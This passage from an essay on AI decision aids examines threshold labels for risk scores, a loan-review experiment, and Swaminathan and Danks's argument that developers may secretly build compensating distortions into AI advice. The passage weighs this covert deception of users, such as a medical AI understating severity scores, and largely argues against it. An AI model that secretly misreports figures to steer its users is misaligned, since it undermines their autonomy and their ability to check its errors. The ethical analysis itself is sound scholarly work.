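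If she sees only "above 0.5", she moves halfway from 0.4 to that group's average probability of 0.75. This brings her to 0.575, so she approves every case in the group. If she sees only "below 0.5", she moves halfway to that group's average of 0.25, which brings her to 0.325, and she rejects every case. She now makes every decision correctly with less information.

This threshold would fail for a manager who starts at 0.2. The upper label would raise her estimate only to 0.475, so she would reject everyone, including those scoring above 0.8, whom she would have approved if she had seen exact scores. Raising the threshold to 0.6 solves part of the problem. The average in the upper group is then 0.8, which raises her estimate to exactly 0.5, and she approves all applicants above 0.6.

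Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under mild conditions, a two-way label can always beat the exact score for a user who misreads the score, if the designer knows what she has concluded from her own information. If the designer doesn't know this, the best single threshold is approximately the score at which the AI alone would approve. This second result assumes that small changes in the threshold have little effect on who follows the label, and that those who follow it resemble other users. For a user who combines the evidence correctly, the designer should show the exact score.

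In a test of the idea, 149 people with experience in the loan industry reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. A label with a threshold of 50% raised accuracy by 4 percentage points compared with the exact probability, and by 6 points compared with no AI. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to the best possible decisions. Participants also decided about 7% faster with the label. Labels with thresholds of 30% and 70% did less well, so the benefit did not come from simplicity alone.

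The reviewers in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked. A manager who has interviewed the applicants might need the exact score to weigh against what she learned. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied a similar approach in fact-checking, where, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, coarser signals were no better than full disclosure. The two studies differ in participants, tasks and assumptions, so it is unclear which difference explains the different results.

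Participants' preferences give some support to coarsening. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let them choose, over half preferred either a two-way label or no AI to the full score. Those who chose a label were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per case to get it. A bank could therefore let each manager choose her display, which would also answer the objection that the bank was withholding information from her.

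Coarse labels can also serve the adviser at the user's expense. The marketplace that grouped honest orders with fraudulent ones used true labels under a known rule. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) analyses a provider that shares the losses from wrong decisions with a user who can pay for a closer review. The provider chooses its categories to influence when the user opens a review, and the categories that do this best can combine cases that call for opposite decisions. A public threshold rules out false labels, but the user still needs to know who chose it and why.

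### When a hidden correction might be permissible

Disclosure would defeat some corrections, such as the understated severity scores for the doctor who favours surgery. Swaminathan and Danks argue that a developer may nevertheless build compensation into a system, even without disclosing it, if five conditions hold:

1. Good evidence shows that the user's particular values harm some person or group.
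2. The developer has a justified belief that a reasonable person in that position would consent if told in advance.
3. The goal that the correction serves has much more moral weight than the user's own goal, and the system can realistically achieve it.
4. The system compensates no more than the goal requires.
5. The system actively limits the negative effects of compensating.

The paper presents these conditions as sufficient, so compensation might also be permissible in other cases. It adds that developers should not deceive users if they can reach the moral goal another way.

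The consent condition concerns the person harmed, who may not be the person the system misleads. In the doctor's case, the person harmed is the patient. Patients would presumably agree to a measure that spares them needless operations, so the condition holds even if the doctor would object strongly. Telling patients about the correction in advance need not defeat it, as long as the doctor does not find out. A hospital could at least ask a panel of patients, although it would be difficult to keep their answer from its doctors.

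Hypothetical consent matters more when the user is also the person harmed. The timid manager would probably agree to a correction, so the bank can simply ask her. As the earlier example showed, she can know about the shading and still decide correctly. If actual consent is easy to get, a guess about what she would have said is a poor substitute.

The hardest case is a user who would endorse the correction in principle but would undo it if she knew its details, such as a manager who decodes the shaded reports without recognising her own timidity. She could consent to a general policy that lets the system alter some figures to offset errors it has found, without learning which figures or by how much. Participants in medical trials agree to something similar when they accept that they may receive a placebo.

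However, a user who gives general consent knows that reports may contain adjustments of unknown size, so she has reason to give all of them less weight. If the developer avoids this by not asking for her consent, it is relying on her ignorance, and it becomes doubtful that she would agree. She might accept a correction of her probabilities and still refuse to work with a system that misleads her. Hypothetical consent therefore seems too weak to justify deceiving a user for her own benefit, unless she has at least agreed to the general practice.

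The other conditions are also harder to satisfy than they look. To have good evidence that a user's values are harmful, the developer must distinguish them from mistaken beliefs and private information, which is often impossible from the user's decisions alone. Limiting how much the adviser compensates for a bias gives little protection once the user responds, because the smallest distortion that achieved the bank's aim kept growing as the lenient manager adapted.

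People other than the user may also read the reports. The algorithm in the earlier example gave a woman a less favourable score than a man who deserved the same score, to offset a judge's leniency towards women. If those scores stay on file, a parole board or another court could take hers at face value and treat her too harshly. A developer would have to count this harm among the negative effects the system must limit, perhaps by storing the raw output separately.

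The main moral objection to compensation is that it interferes with the user's autonomy, her right and ability to make her own decisions. Swaminathan and Danks accept that the doctor's AI manipulates her indirectly, but note that training her to want something else would also infringe her autonomy, because it would aim to change her values.

Swaminathan and Danks reply that the doctor's decisions affect other people. The correction protects patients, so it is not paternalism, which restricts people for their own good. Biomedical ethics requires balancing respect for autonomy against beneficence, the duty to act for the benefit of others. They hold that beneficence should prevail when there is reason to expect that a user's biases will lead to bad outcomes for others. They apply this to both the doctor and a judge whose biases may harm defendants.

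The reply defeats the claim that the doctor may decide as she likes. Her authority over patients exists for their benefit, and a wish to perform interesting operations gives her no right to operate. Harm to patients justifies limiting her decisions, but a hospital can do that openly. Justifying secrecy also requires showing that open methods would fail. Swaminathan and Danks cite evidence that other ways of reducing bias have been ineffective in many domains, but a developer would have to show this for the case at hand.

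Secrecy also removes a safeguard against the AI's errors. Swaminathan and Danks argue that AI systems lack the cognitive biases that distort human judgement, but they concede that many are at least as biased as people. If the diagnostic AI underestimates severity in some group of patients, a doctor who knows that it subtracts 15 points can question the result, while one who doesn't know may trust it and send a sick patient home. A hospital could instead require a second opinion before surgery, which would protect patients from the doctor's preference for surgery and keep the severity scores accurate for everyone who uses them.
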